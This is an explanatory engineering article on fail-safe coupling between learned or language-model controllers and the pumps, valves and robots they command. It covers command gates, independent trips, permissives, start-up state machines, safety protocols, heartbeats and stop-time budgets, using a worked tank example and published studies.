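# Fail-safe coupling between AI controllers and the actuators they command

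## The parts of the coupling and the terms used

Fail-safe coupling means connecting a controller to the equipment it commands so that expected failures, such as a broken wire or a dead power supply, leave the equipment in a harmless state. The practice is far older than artificial intelligence, and railways, lifts, boilers and chemical plants all depend on it. Engineers have now begun to use learned software as the controller, such as a neural network that sets a motor's speed or a language-model agent that sends commands to a plant's control computer.

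Here, an AI controller only proposes commands, and an actuator carries them out. The actuator may be a physical device, such as a pump or a robot joint, or a software interface that changes records in a database. The coupling is everything between the two: the links that carry the command, the checks and timers, and the switches that can cut the power. The coupling largely determines whether a bad command leads to a bad event.

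### The tank example

A learned controller sets the speed of a pump that fills a 1,000 L tank. The pump delivers at most 5 L/s, and the working level is 700 L. A command gate between the controller and the pump admits, alters or rejects each proposed command and enforces a limit of 800 L. An independent trip with its own level sensor cuts the pump's power if the level reaches 850 L.

Worst-case calculations assume no outflow from the tank, because the outlet valve may well be shut when the pump runs away. Under that assumption, a pump at full speed raises the level from 700 L to the gate's limit in 20 seconds, to the trip point in 30 and to the brim in 60.

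### One command on its way to the pump

Suppose the level is 690 L and the controller proposes 4 L/s. It calculated this rate from its inputs, chiefly the level reading, and has no separate evidence that the reading is correct. Some designs guard against bad inputs at this first step. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes a control system for a fusion research device in which a controller computes no actuator command if any of its inputs carries an error. This helps with errors that something upstream has flagged, but it misses silent faults, which raise no flag, such as a sensor stuck at a believable value.

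On the link, industrial safety protocols number each message, add a checksum and run a watchdog, a timer that trips the actuator unless valid messages keep arriving. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses one such protocol, PROFIsafe, over ordinary wireless. The receiver can establish that a message is complete, in order and recent, but not that it is sensible, so a command for 5 L/s into a nearly full tank passes all these checks.

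The gate is the part that judges a command's content, and how well it can do that depends on the information it receives. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the clearest account of this limit. Under the paper's rules, the command "open inlet valve for filling" is safe when the tank is half full and unsafe when it is 96 percent full. A gate that receives only the text gives the same answer in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the expected number of right answers across the two cases is still exactly one.

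They then put 15 such pairs to four openly available language models. No model got more than one pair right when given the text alone or the text plus the plant's rules. When the prompt also contained the machine's current state, the models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right. The models were small (7 to 24 billion parameters), and the researchers wrote the small test themselves, so the scores are weak evidence about stronger systems. The impossibility argument, however, holds for a model of any size.

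The state also has to be current. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, requires fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds before any command is permitted. In the tank, a reading ten seconds old can be off by 50 L, the full difference between the gate's limit and the trip.

The trip uses one sensor and one threshold. It receives no copy of the command and cannot distinguish a faulty controller from a leaking valve. It doesn't need to, because the right response above 850 L is the same in both cases. This simplicity also makes it possible to test the trip from end to end.

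Power reaches the pump through a contactor, a heavy relay that stays closed only while current flows through its coil. The normal speed command goes to the variable-speed drive, which runs its own software. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that programmable elements in drives can fail in ways that are hard to predict, and considers it normally practicable for the trip signal to act directly on the final contactor. Opening the contactor cuts power to the drive even if the drive does not respond to a zero-speed command.

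The last part is the actuator, here the pump. HSE calls actuators "frequently the most unreliable part of the tripping process". A valid command does not guarantee the matching motion. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots that run on large models, lists brakes, grippers and joint locks that fail through wear, heat, wiring faults or loss of power. It also lists attackers who override good commands inside the motor's own controller. Evidence that a command took effect should therefore come from as close to the effect as possible. HSE's examples are measuring cooling-water flow instead of relying on a "pump stopped" signal, and measuring stirrer torque instead of shaft speed, because a shaft that has lost its blades still turns.

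### Permissives, interlocks and trips

A permissive is a condition that must hold before actuation may start. LibreTexts' *Permissive and Interlock Circuits* gives the example of a furnace burner with switches for fuel pressure, air flow, damper position and the access door. The switches are wired in series, so any open switch prevents the start. In Rockwell Automation's *Process Permissives (PPERM)*, the manual for a widely sold type of controller, permissives no longer apply once the equipment has power. If a locked pump door is only a permissive, opening the door while the pump is running does not stop the pump.

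"Interlock" has several meanings. LibreTexts reserves the word for circuits that prevent two incompatible actions, such as driving a motor forwards and backwards at once. HSE describes an interlock as blocking control actions that might start a hazard and resetting itself when the condition clears. For AI systems, it is best to define an interlock broadly, as any logic or hardware that prevents or stops actuation unless stated conditions hold.

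A trip is an interlock that moves the equipment to its safe state when it detects a fault or a limit, and holds it there until someone resets it. If the tank's trip reset itself, the pump would stop at 850 L, restart under the same faulty controller when the tank drained to 849 L, and repeat this cycle over and over. HSE accepts self-resetting trips only with adequate justification. *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (2025) applies the same idea to a learned controller on heavy machinery. A latched function disables the neural network once performance leaves its set bounds, and a more conventional backup controller runs for the rest of the operating cycle.

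The safe state is the condition in which a particular hazard cannot develop, so it depends on the hazard. When the hazard is a tank overflowing, the safe state is "pump off", but if the same pump supplied cooling water to a chemical reactor, switching it off would create the hazard.

### Why loss of power usually stops the machine

In a fail-safe design, the expected failures lead to the safe state. For the tank, the trip's sensor holds a contact closed while the level is below 850 L. Current through that contact keeps the contactor closed, and the contactor feeds the pump. The pump stops if a high level opens the contact, and also if a wire is cut, a fuse blows or the supply fails. If the trip instead had to send current to stop the pump, nobody would notice a cut wire until the tank overfilled.

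Measurements can follow the same principle. On the common 4–20 mA loop, the lowest valid reading is 4 mA, so a reading of zero means a broken wire. Without that offset, a broken wire on a tank's level sensor would look like an empty tank, and the controller would run the fill pump at full power.

The principle causes some needless stops, and it doesn't cover every failure. If a contactor's contacts have welded together, the pump keeps running even with no current in the coil. The Siemens emergency-stop design that Ding and colleagues take as their reference therefore uses two contactors and monitors both. "Fail-safe" always refers to some list of expected failures, so it's worth asking which failures are on it.

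Some machines are not safe when switched off. A walking humanoid robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone. Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a safety chain around a humanoid's work cell, with a light curtain, an emergency stop and a safety-rated control computer. They judged that established methods could assess the chain up to the stop command. They could not certify the robot's response, because its safe state is a balanced standstill that lasts only as long as the balancing software works.

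In such cases, designers tend towards fail-operational systems, which keep working after a failure. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, defines the idea for automatic landing. If a first failure leaves the system unable to keep working after another, it must still be fail-passive, which in aviation means roughly that it may hand the landing back to the pilots but must not push the aircraft off its path. Total loss of the system below a set height must be "extremely remote". Meeting that requirement takes redundant subsystems, which would not be worth their cost on a tank that is safe with the pump off, and EASA requires special precautions against the subsystems failing together.

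### Keeping protection apart from control

The tank's trip has its own path to the contactor and its own sensor, even though the controller already has a level reading. If the two shared a sensor, one fault could both create a danger and disable the trip that protects against it. For example, if the shared sensor stuck at 650 L, the controller would keep filling, the gate would approve, and the trip would never act.

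A rough calculation shows the size of this effect. HSE does not let an operator claim fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 a year, for an ordinary control system. If the trip fails on one in 100 demands (occasions on which it has to act), and the two systems fail independently, the tank overflows about once in 1,100 years. If one control failure in ten also disables the trip, through a shared sensor or power supply, the tank overflows about once in 105 years. Making the trip ten times more reliable would then barely help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared part.

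The United States makes separation a design criterion for nuclear power plants, listed as "Separation of Protection and Control Systems" on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations. How much separation is needed depends on the potential harm. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, accepts that most non-power facilities, such as research reactors, can pose an acceptably small risk without it, though high-power test reactors may need it.

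Designs for AI controllers differ in how far they separate the safety functions from the AI. For AI-run laboratories, *Safe-SDL* (2026) puts a final safety layer on dedicated hardware with verified firmware, independent of the software above it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) uses one computer, which a hypervisor (software that splits a machine into isolated compartments) divides between the learned components and the safety functions. The second arrangement is cheaper, but both compartments depend on the same chip and power supply, and HSE wants designers to account for this kind of sharing.

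### What an AI controller changes

In guidance written when parts of the main functional-safety standard were still in draft, HSE calls the use of a learning system for direct process control "novel" and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued the more recent *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025 with partners from six other countries.

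An AI controller can send wrong commands without crashing. A conventional controller can too if a sensor reading is wrong, but a learned controller can do so even when its inputs are correct. If it sends "5 L/s" on time and in the right format every second until the tank overflows, the watchdog will not trip. CISA and its partners warn that language models can fabricate plausible outputs, conclude that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, and ask for a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

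An AI controller's behaviour also changes with each update. HSE wants a control system's claimed failure rate to be based on operating experience in a similar application, reliability analysis or industry data. A retrained controller is a new system in this respect, so its predecessor's thousands of hours without incident are poor evidence about it. Training can even produce a controller that relies on the trip for stopping (a learned fault).

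The number of attempts also matters, because a controller that proposes a command every second makes 86,400 proposals a day. If the gate wrongly admits one unsafe proposal in 10,000, the chance that it admits at least one of 1,000 unsafe proposals is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5 percent. This calculation assumes that the verdicts are independent. A gate built from fixed rules violates that assumption because it returns the same verdict for the same command in the same state, so repeating a rejected command won't get it admitted unless the command or the state changes. The assumption is closer to the truth when the gate is a language model. Taukoor and colleagues found two models whose majority answer to an identical prompt changed from one batch of five calls to the next.

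Frequent mistakes also reduce the protection behind the gate. HSE classes a safety function as "low demand" if it has to act no more than once a year, and the figure of one overflow in 1,100 years assumed that the controller would make the trip act much less often than that. If the controller pushes the level to 850 L once a week, the same trip, still failing on one demand in 100, allows an overflow about every two years.

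## Blocking actuation until the downstream system is ready

A start-up check joins its permissives with a logical AND, so all of them must be met. In the tank example, the pump may start only with proof that the inlet valve is open, the stirrer is running and the level is below 800 L. A pump that pushes against a shut valve overheats, the liquid in this tank settles if nothing stirs it, and above 800 L the gate would reject any filling command anyway.

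A fail-safe coupling blocks actuation by default and allows it only while there is evidence that every readiness condition is met. Blocked actuation therefore doesn't necessarily mean danger. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, which may be under perfect control when it is empty and its beam permit has been withdrawn.

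Permits can also form a chain. *Beam Transfer and Machine Protection* (2016) explains that the SPS, a smaller accelerator that feeds the LHC, must not release its beam unless the LHC's injection permit is true. That permit depends on the LHC's own beam permit, so a problem in the LHC blocks the SPS from sending beam. A plant can chain its pumps and tanks in the same way, provided the chain runs in one direction, because two systems that each wait for the other will never start.

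Some software permits actuation by default. Rockwell Automation's permissive block has 32 inputs, and each starts out as true, which the block's standard settings treat as OK. An engineer who needs only three inputs can therefore leave the rest unconnected. But if someone forgets to connect the stirrer signal, the block treats the stirrer as running. Engineers can find such a mistake by making each condition false in turn and confirming that the pump stays off.

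Each added permissive makes it more likely that a legitimate start will be blocked. If each signal wrongly reads "not ready" 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, three signals block about 3 percent of legitimate starts and 32 signals block about 28 percent. Operators then want a bypass. Rockwell's block allows one only for conditions that an engineer has marked as bypassable, and an OPC Foundation specification for subsea equipment makes the right to override depend on the operator's access level. An AI controller should not have that right, because a permissive gives no protection against a controller that can bypass it.

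### The start-up sequence

The AND gives an answer for a single moment. A state machine turns it into a sequence in which the pump has to pass through every earlier state before it can run. One for the tank could look like this:

| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Ready | Fresh signals show the valve open, the stirrer running and the level below 800 L, and no trip is active |
| Ready | Off | Any of these conditions fails or becomes unknown |
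| Ready | Armed | The controller requests a start; the contactor closes, but the drive holds the speed at zero |
| Armed | Running | New readings confirm all three conditions, a feedback contact confirms that the contactor closed, the drive reports no fault, and the gate admits a speed command |
| Armed | Off | A condition fails, the controller cancels, or 10 seconds pass without an admitted command |
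| Running | Off | The controller requests a stop |
| Running | Tripped | The valve leaves its open position, the stirrer stops, no flow appears within 3 seconds of a speed command, or the watchdog expires |
| Any state | Tripped | The independent level trip acts at 850 L |
| Tripped | Off | A person resets the trip after the cause has gone |

Suppose an AI controller commands a plant to fill a tank. The plant's control computer first opens the valve and starts the stirrer, keeping the pump off. *Sugar Shack 4.0* (Bernard, Grondin and Lavoie, 2025) reports that motorised valves at a maple syrup plant in Quebec typically reached their position about six seconds after the command. With a similar valve, the tank's state machine stays in Off for six seconds and then moves to Ready. If the pump started on the "open" command alone, it would spend those six seconds pushing against a shut or partly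 open valve.

The Armed state separates applying power from starting motion. If the drive still holds an old command for 5 L/s, closing the contactor must not start the pump at that speed. Armed is also the first state in which the coupling can check that the contactor has closed and the drive is healthy. A "5 L/s" command from the controller produces no movement in any state other than Armed or Running.

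Industrial drives already block movement in a similar way. Synapticon's *CiA 402*, a drive maker's guide to the common standard, describes eight states and sixteen transitions, with movement possible only in the state "Operation Enabled". In SEW-Eurodrive's *State machine*, a table for that company's drives, any holding brake stays on in every state before that one. But these states describe only the drive, which can be working properly while the tank's valve is shut, so the tank's conditions need their own logic ahead of the drive.

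Some conditions also have to hold after the start. Rockwell Automation's *Process Interlocks (PINTLK)* describes a separate block for these conditions, which the controller evaluates continuously and uses to stop equipment that is already running. *PLC UNICOS architecture* describes a similar division in CERN's control framework, with separate inputs for a start interlock, a temporary stop and a full stop. In the tank, the valve and stirrer conditions must hold both at the start and while the pump is running. The 800 L condition is only needed for starting, because the gate enforces that limit once the pump is running, with the trip as a backup.

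### Commanded and sensed states

"The valve is open" can mean that the control computer has switched on the output that opens the valve, or that a switch on the valve has detected the open position. Only the switch reading is evidence that the valve is open. Strubin, writing about control systems at CERN, uses separate variables for the command and the status. The command can be Run or Stop, while the status can also be RunningUp or RunningDown, and a stuck valve is reported as a separate fault.

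Many valves have a limit switch at each end of their travel, which gives four possible readings. If only the open switch is active, the valve is open, and if only the closed switch is active, it is shut. If neither is active, the valve is moving or has stuck partway. A valve can't be open and shut at once, so if both are active, at least one switch or wire is faulty. Only the first reading should count as ready, even if the valve has been commanded open for an hour.

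A limit switch detects the position of the valve stem, but the stem can break away from the part that blocks the pipe. Flow would be better evidence that the valve is open, but there is no flow until the pump runs, so the table uses the limit switch for starting and adds a flow check three seconds later. The stirrer can run before the pump starts, so the torque measurement from HSE's example is available by then.

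TOTEM, an experiment at the LHC, also uses different evidence before and during operation. Its detectors sit in housings called Roman pots, which move close to the beam. According to *The First 1 1/2 Years of TOTEM Roman Pot Operation at LHC* (2011), the interlock blocks injection unless every pot is touching the microswitch at its home position. Once beam is circulating, the pots may move in if the operating mode allows it, and the interlock compares each pot's measured position with the limits for that mode. A pot outside its limits causes a beam dump and automatic withdrawal of the pots.

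Feedback is sometimes optional. The valve block in Schneider Electric's software has one setting that turns on feedback supervision and another that sets how many seconds the valve has to respond. The block does not check whether the valve moved if supervision is off. With supervision on, a three-second limit for a valve that needs six would make the block report a fault on every start.

The controller must also distinguish waiting from failure. Sepasoft's *Permissive Start*, a manual for batch-production software, describes equipment that accepts a start command but stays idle until a condition is met, such as someone closing a door. Without a setting for this case, the software may treat this correct behaviour as a communication error. An AI controller likewise needs to know that the equipment is waiting, and preferably which condition is unmet, or it may keep resending a command the equipment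 has already accepted.

### Missing, stale and contradictory signals

A readiness signal can be true, false or unknown, and the AND condition should treat unknown as false. A dead sensor, an overdue message and two switches with contradictory readings all give "not ready". CERN's framework helps here by marking errors on the input channel and signals that an operator is simulating. A simulated "valve open" signal is useful for testing the software, but it is not evidence that the valve is open.

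Staleness is harder to detect because an old value looks the same as a new one. Bernard and colleagues' devices sample every signal once a second, and messages typically reach the server in about a tenth of a second, so a reading is normally at most about 1.1 seconds old. If the tank had the same network, a three-second age limit would tolerate one lost message but reject the last reading from a sensor that had stopped sending.

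A reading's age has to count from the time of measurement. The Quebec plant uses MQTT, a messaging system that can store the last message on a topic and deliver it to a program that connects later. That program could then treat an hour-old "valve open" message as current. A timestamp from the device shows when the reading was taken, as long as the clocks agree. The plant's software also discards readings that have not changed, which keeps the logic simple. The age check has to come before this filter, because after it a valve that hasn't moved looks the same as a sensor that has died: no readings arrive in either case.

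### The gap between checking and acting

A condition can change between the check and the action. Most plants run their logic on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeats a fixed cycle. It copies all its inputs into memory, runs the program on that copy, and writes the outputs. If the valve starts to close just after the PLC copies its inputs, the program still treats it as open for the rest of that cycle, and the stop command goes out only at the end of the next one.

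Vázquez Muñiz, Ortolá Vidal and Blanco Viñuela, in *Introducing Fast Interlocks in the UNICOS-CPC Framework*, measured this delay on a Siemens PLC at CERN. The response took up to two cycles, as theory predicts. For faster protection, they let an urgent input interrupt the program, which cut the average response to about 3 milliseconds regardless of cycle length. But the interrupt could change data that the main program was halfway through using, so they had to block interrupts during some steps and limit which parts of the program could share data.

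With a cycle of 100 milliseconds, the tank's delay is at most 0.2 seconds, in which the pump can move 1 L at full flow. Networks are slower. In Quebec, about two to three seconds passed between a command and the first sign of movement, with delays clustered around two and three seconds because feedback arrived once a second. In three seconds, the tank's pump can move 15 L, and a valve that takes four seconds to close can get most of the way shut.

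Checking the condition again just before the action, as the Armed state does, shortens the gap between check and action but cannot close it. The remaining gap requires either an interlock that monitors the condition while the pump runs or a lock that stops anyone from changing the condition in the meantime.

### Locks, wires and software

Trapped keys provide such a lock without any electronics. Suppose that locking the tank's inlet valve open releases a key, and that the pump's power isolator needs this key to switch on and holds it until switched off. Nobody can then shut the valve while the pump has power, because unlocking the valve requires the same key. This prevents actions in the wrong order, even during software faults and power cuts. It fails if someone has a duplicate key, and it can't detect a broken valve stem or a high tank level. It also needs a person to carry the key, so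 it suits maintenance access better than a pump that a controller starts 40 times a day.

LibreTexts describes another mechanical lock, for motors that can run in both directions. A lever joins the two contactors so that they cannot both close, even if a wiring fault energises both coils. The textbook advises adding the electrical interlock as well, because it is simple.

Hard-wired contacts in series need no software either. Like the tank's trip circuit, they stop the pump when a wire breaks or the supply fails. They don't detect a short circuit across a contact, which looks the same as a permanent ready signal. With three contacts in series, a short across the stirrer's contact leaves the other two working, and nobody notices the fault until the stirrer fails.

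Two-channel safety outputs address that weakness. A light curtain or guard switch of this type signals "yes" by putting 24 volts on each of two wires. It periodically drops each wire to zero volts, too briefly to release the contactor, and reads the voltage back. If the voltage stays up, the wire is shorted to the supply. The device tests the two wires at different times, so a drop on both at once means they are touching. A broken wire gives zero volts and stops the machine. Many of these devices also read a contact on the relay they control to detect whether it has failed to open. These tests cover only the electrical path, so they can't detect a sensor aimed at the wrong place, which produces the same wrong signal on both channels.

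The LHC's beam permit likewise depends on a signal that keeps changing. *Fibre Monitoring System for the Beam Permit Loops at the LHC* (2015) describes two signals for each beam, at 9.375 and 8.375 MHz, which travel around the ring in opposite directions through optical fibre. Each of 17 interlock controllers passes the signal on only if all its local inputs are true. A transmitter that dies or sticks on does not produce a false permit, because it emits darkness or steady light instead of a changing signal.

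Software permissives can check conditions that are impossible or impractical to hardwire, such as the age of a reading or a limit that depends on the operating mode. But they depend on the processor, program and settings all being right, and a forgotten input or a bypass left on after maintenance gives false permission to actuate.

None of these checks stops two operations from using the same pipe at once. Each may find the valves in the right position and then move them in a way that conflicts with the other. Bernard and colleagues solved this by giving each operation exclusive use of the piping it needs. Their plant has 50 valves and three pumps, and the software divides the shared piping into five lines. An operation must claim every line it needs in a single step before it moves anything. If any of those lines is busy, it gets none and joins a queue, so two operations can't each hold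 a line that the other is waiting for. After a fault, the software shuts the valves and stops the pump on the affected lines, then keeps those lines locked until a person intervenes.

The team reports that the claims worked throughout the 2025 season of about six weeks, with no misrouted commands. This result covers only one plant and comes from the people who built the system. The published algorithm grants a new request whenever its lines are free, without checking the queue, so a series of small jobs can keep a larger one waiting, but the software sends a warning when a request has waited unusually long.

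Claims work only if every task is limited to moving valves on lines it has claimed. In Quebec, engineers wrote each operation to follow this rule. An AI controller that can address valves directly may not follow it, so the command gate has to reject commands for any line the controller doesn't hold a claim on.

### When a language model writes the start-up logic

Engineers have begun to use language models to write PLC programs, including the conditions for starting each step. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) tests such programs against a simulated plant. One generated program tells a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift without confirming the grip. If the gripper closes slowly, though still within its specified range, the lift goes up and leaves the workpiece behind.

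A longer wait would fix this case if it covered the slowest permitted gripper, but it would not help with a jammed gripper or a missing workpiece. A sensor that confirms the grip covers all three cases. The models' instructions stated that "an output command is not proof that its physical action has finished".

The benchmark has 100 tasks, half on positioning devices and half on handling material. Easy tasks involve one basic function, medium tasks link several functions within one job, and hard tasks involve independent jobs that share equipment. The researchers ran each program under several conditions, with different starting states, device speeds or incoming requests, which gives 473 pairs of task and condition. Their reference programs succeeded in all 473 without a safety violation, so the tasks are solvable.

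Each model wrote three programs per task, for 1,419 runs per model. The table gives success rates in percent. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, is the share of runs with a safety violation among programs that were fit to run.

| Model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 25 | 63 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97 | 14 | 61 | 15 |
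| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 | 19 | 53 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81 | 3 | 49 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 75 | 1 | 38 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 0 | 2 | 26 |

The gap between the top two models is within the margin of error. The drop on hard tasks is far larger. This may be because shared equipment is difficult to coordinate, but the hard tasks also have many more signals, which could also explain the drop. Checking each program's format, inputs and outputs gave little assurance, since 37 percent of the GPT-5.5 runs that passed this check still failed the task or broke a safety rule.

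These scores may understate what the models can do, because each had a single attempt per program, without tools or test runs. Four workflows that let GPT-5.5 revise its code after compiler errors or formal checks brought no consistent improvement, but none showed the model how the plant had responded. The simulation leaves out contact forces, and the researchers have not compared it with real equipment, so the violation rates don't carry over to a factory.

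Kim and colleagues doubled the completion deadline and ran the same programs again. Of the 2,429 failed runs that had missed a completion deadline, only 45 then succeeded, so most of these failures were not caused by slowness. Some of the others may have been waiting for a signal that could never come, but we can't tell how many from the deadline data alone.

In one case, a program had to release a workpiece onto a receiver, and a sensor signaled when the receiver had the workpiece. The program treated that signal as "ready to receive" and waited for it before releasing, although the signal could only come after the release. This is like requiring flow before starting the pump that produces it. Defaulting to "not ready" makes such a mistake harmless, but the machine never releases the workpiece, and an operator under pressure may well bypass the interlock.

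This program had also passed formal verification, a mathematical check that code satisfies stated properties. The workflow had used the same language model to write both the code and the properties, and both contained the same misreading of the sensor. Verification ran out of time on most of the workflow's tasks. On the 11 tasks where it succeeded, the programs completed 37 of 40 runs without a safety violation, and all three failures came from this program. One simulator run was enough to expose the error, because the gripper stayed shut throughout.

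## Heartbeats, deadlines and the time available to stop

If the tank's controller crashes while the pump is delivering 5 L/s, the drive keeps running the pump at the last speed it received and the level keeps rising. The coupling has to detect that the controller has stopped sending signals early enough to stop the pump before the tank overflows.

The tank's controller sends a command every second, and the watchdog trips the pump if 3 seconds pass without a valid one. Engineers use the term "heartbeat" for a regular signal that shows the controller is still running. It can be the command itself or a separate message.

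The watchdog has to run outside the controller's own computer, or one crash could stop both. In *Reactive Approach Generalization*, a design from the chip maker Microchip, a second chip monitors the main processor. The second chip has its own power supply and sensors and can disconnect the main power with a relay or an explosive fuse.

A short timeout stops the pump sooner but causes more needless trips. Suppose the link loses one message in 1,000 at random. Two losses in a row use up the tank's 3 seconds, which causes a needless trip about every 12 days. With a 4-second timeout, a needless trip would take three losses in a row and happen about once in 32 years, but a real crash would let in 5 L more. The 32-year figure is optimistic because wireless links tend to lose messages in bursts.

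### Checking messages at both ends

Networks can lose, repeat, delay and scramble messages. One remedy is to certify every part of the network for safety, which the trade magazine Control Design notes includes the switches, routers and repeaters. Protocols such as PROFIsafe and Safety over EtherCAT avoid this by treating the network as a "black channel". Phoenix Contact's *Black channel principle* traces the term to IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, and describes it as a channel with unsecured properties. The sender adds extra information to each message and the receiver checks it, so nobody has to trust the equipment in between.

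The table follows Control Design's list of errors and remedies, with examples from the tank.

| Error | Example | Checks that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | "1 L/s" arrives as "5 L/s" | Checksum |
| Repetition | An old "5 L/s" arrives again after "0 L/s" | Sequence number |
| Loss | "0 L/s" never arrives | Sequence number, time limit |
| Wrong order | "0 L/s" overtakes an earlier "5 L/s" | Sequence number |
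| Delay | "5 L/s" arrives 20 seconds late | Time limit |
| Insertion | A command for another pump arrives | Sequence number, time limit, sender and receiver codes |
| Masquerade | An ordinary message passes for a safety message | Time limit, sender and receiver codes, checksum |

A checksum is a number that the sender calculates from the message and the receiver recalculates. If a message arrives thoroughly scrambled, an n-bit checksum still matches by chance once in 2^n cases. Suppose one in 1,000 of the tank's messages arrives scrambled, or about 86 a day. A 16-bit checksum would then miss one about every two years, and a 32-bit checksum one in about 136,000 years.

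The network's own checksums can miss corrupted messages, because a router that corrupts a message in its memory can send it on with a new checksum that matches the corrupted version. Detecting forged messages takes a cryptographic code with a secret key, since anyone who knows the formula for an ordinary checksum can calculate one for a forged message.

Messages that fail a check must not restart the watchdog. Control Engineering's *Black-channel approach to functional safety* describes this rule in Safety over EtherCAT, where only properly processed safety data restarts the watchdog. After an error, the device goes to its safe state and the safety controller has to set up the connection again.

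Delay is harder to detect than the table suggests. If a faulty router holds every message for 20 seconds, the messages still arrive once a second, in order and with correct checksums, so a watchdog that only measures the gaps between them never expires. A timestamp on each message exposes the delay, as it does with sensor readings, if the sender's and receiver's clocks agree.

The receiver can also measure the round trip, which needs only one clock. Spot, a four-legged robot, does this with a challenge and response. According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, each reply from the robot contains a new number, which the client must send back with every bit flipped. A wrong answer does not restart the timer. The client cannot answer until it receives the number, so a slow link in either direction makes the answer late.

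Old messages can also come from a buffer on the receiving computer. In *RTDE times out after 10s*, a user of a robot arm's data interface reports pausing for 11 seconds before reading from it. The program often received two stale messages before it detected that the connection was lost.

### What a heartbeat proves

A heartbeat proves that a process is running and that its messages get through, but not that the commands are sensible. It may not even prove that the part of the program that chooses commands is still working.

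An external computer can fly a drone that runs PX4, an open-source autopilot, by sending it setpoints, which are targets such as a position or a speed. PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)* describes two ways to send them. With the MAVLink protocol, the setpoints also serve as the heartbeat, so the autopilot reacts if they stop. With ROS 2, a robotics framework, the heartbeat is a separate message, and PX4 "won't trigger a failsafe if setpoints aren't sent regularly". If the planning software freezes while another part of the program keeps sending heartbeats, the drone continues with its last setpoint.

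Resending the last setpoint has a similar effect. In the forum post *Offboard mode*, a developer objects to a timer that does this automatically, because it can hide a crash in the separate program that calculates the setpoints. In the developer's system, the drone should leave external control if that program crashes.

The remedy is to make the heartbeat depend on finished work. In a tank-level controller, each command could carry the time of the level reading it was based on, and the watchdog timer would restart only if that reading was newer than the last. The watchdog would then detect a frozen planner, but not one that misreads a new level reading.

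A stream of commands can also degrade without stopping, and a watchdog gives no sign of trouble until its limit has passed. *AI Flight Integrity Observer*, a monitoring tool for PX4, gave no warning when its developer added delays of up to 80 milliseconds to the AI computer in a simulated circular flight. At 150 milliseconds it warned of irregular timing, and at 300 milliseconds it also reported stale streams. The developer ran this single simulated mission to demonstrate the tool, so the thresholds may not hold for other drones.

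### What the equipment does when messages stop

When messages stop, the equipment can hold the last command, ramp down or lose power at once. With any watchdog, it follows the last command at least until the timer expires. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* recommends a short timeout for a pilot's manual control for this reason.

Some equipment, such as the industrial arms that Universal Robots' *Real-Time Data Exchange (RTDE) Guide* covers, keeps the last input values it received indefinitely by default. A programmer can add a watchdog by setting a minimum update rate. The example in the company's *rtde_set_watchdog* is 10 updates a second, which allows a gap of a tenth of a second. If updates arrive too slowly, the robot's program pauses by default, but the programmer can choose "stop" or "ignore" instead.

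Drones cannot simply switch off in the air. *Copter Commands in Guided Mode*, from the documentation for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, tells users to resend velocity and acceleration commands every second. The vehicle begins to stop after 3 seconds without one, so a drone flying at 5 m/s covers 15 m before it slows down. PX4 requires two messages a second. If they stop for longer than a timeout set by the operator, PX4 leaves external control and lands or takes another configured action. For most failures, it first holds for a set delay so that the user can override the action, and that delay must also fit within the time available to stop.

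Not every command needs a timeout. In *SET_POSITION_TARGET_LOCAL_NED does not "time out" when sending velocity*, a user reports that ArduPilot's position commands don't expire. This makes sense because "fly to this point" has an end, unlike "fly north at 1 m/s". For the tank, "add 20 L" is safer than "pump at 4 L/s" for the same reason, as long as something other than the AI controller measures the 20 L.

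Spot cuts motor power if a client fails to check in. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that an abrupt cut makes the robot drop, and recommends a stop that lets it settle before power is cut. The protection also depends on the timeout setting, which can be as long as 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours. Since version 3.3, the robot can also run without this heartbeat.

Holding a 5 L/s command indefinitely would leave only the level trip to stop the pump from filling the tank. Cutting power lets in at most 20 L during the pump's 4-second run-down. Ramping the flow down steadily over 10 seconds lets in 25 L and puts less strain on the pipes, but it relies on the drive to follow the ramp. The tank has room for either amount, so the choice depends on the equipment, as it does for the other kinds of stop covered later.

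### The time budget

Process safety time is the time from the start of a dangerous deviation to harm if nothing intervenes. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* cites the IEC 61508 definition, which measures this time from the failure in the process or its control system. In our example, the process safety time is 60 seconds, which is how long the tank takes to fill from its working level of 700 L to the brim.

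Only part of this time is available to the level trip, because 30 seconds pass before the level reaches 850 L. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) therefore separates the time before the trip point from the time after it. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, uses "process safety time" only for the time after the trip point. For the tank, the two usages differ by a factor of two, so anyone who quotes a process safety time should state where it starts.

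Detection, logic and the actuator's run-down must together take less than the time available. For the tank, the sums are:

| | Watchdog | Level trip |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 s | 1 s |
| Logic | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Pump run-down | 4 s | 4 s |
| Total | 7.5 s | 5.5 s |
| Most liquid that can enter | 37.5 L | 27.5 L |

The last row assumes full flow until the pump has stopped. If the flow fell steadily during the run-down, each figure would be 10 L lower.

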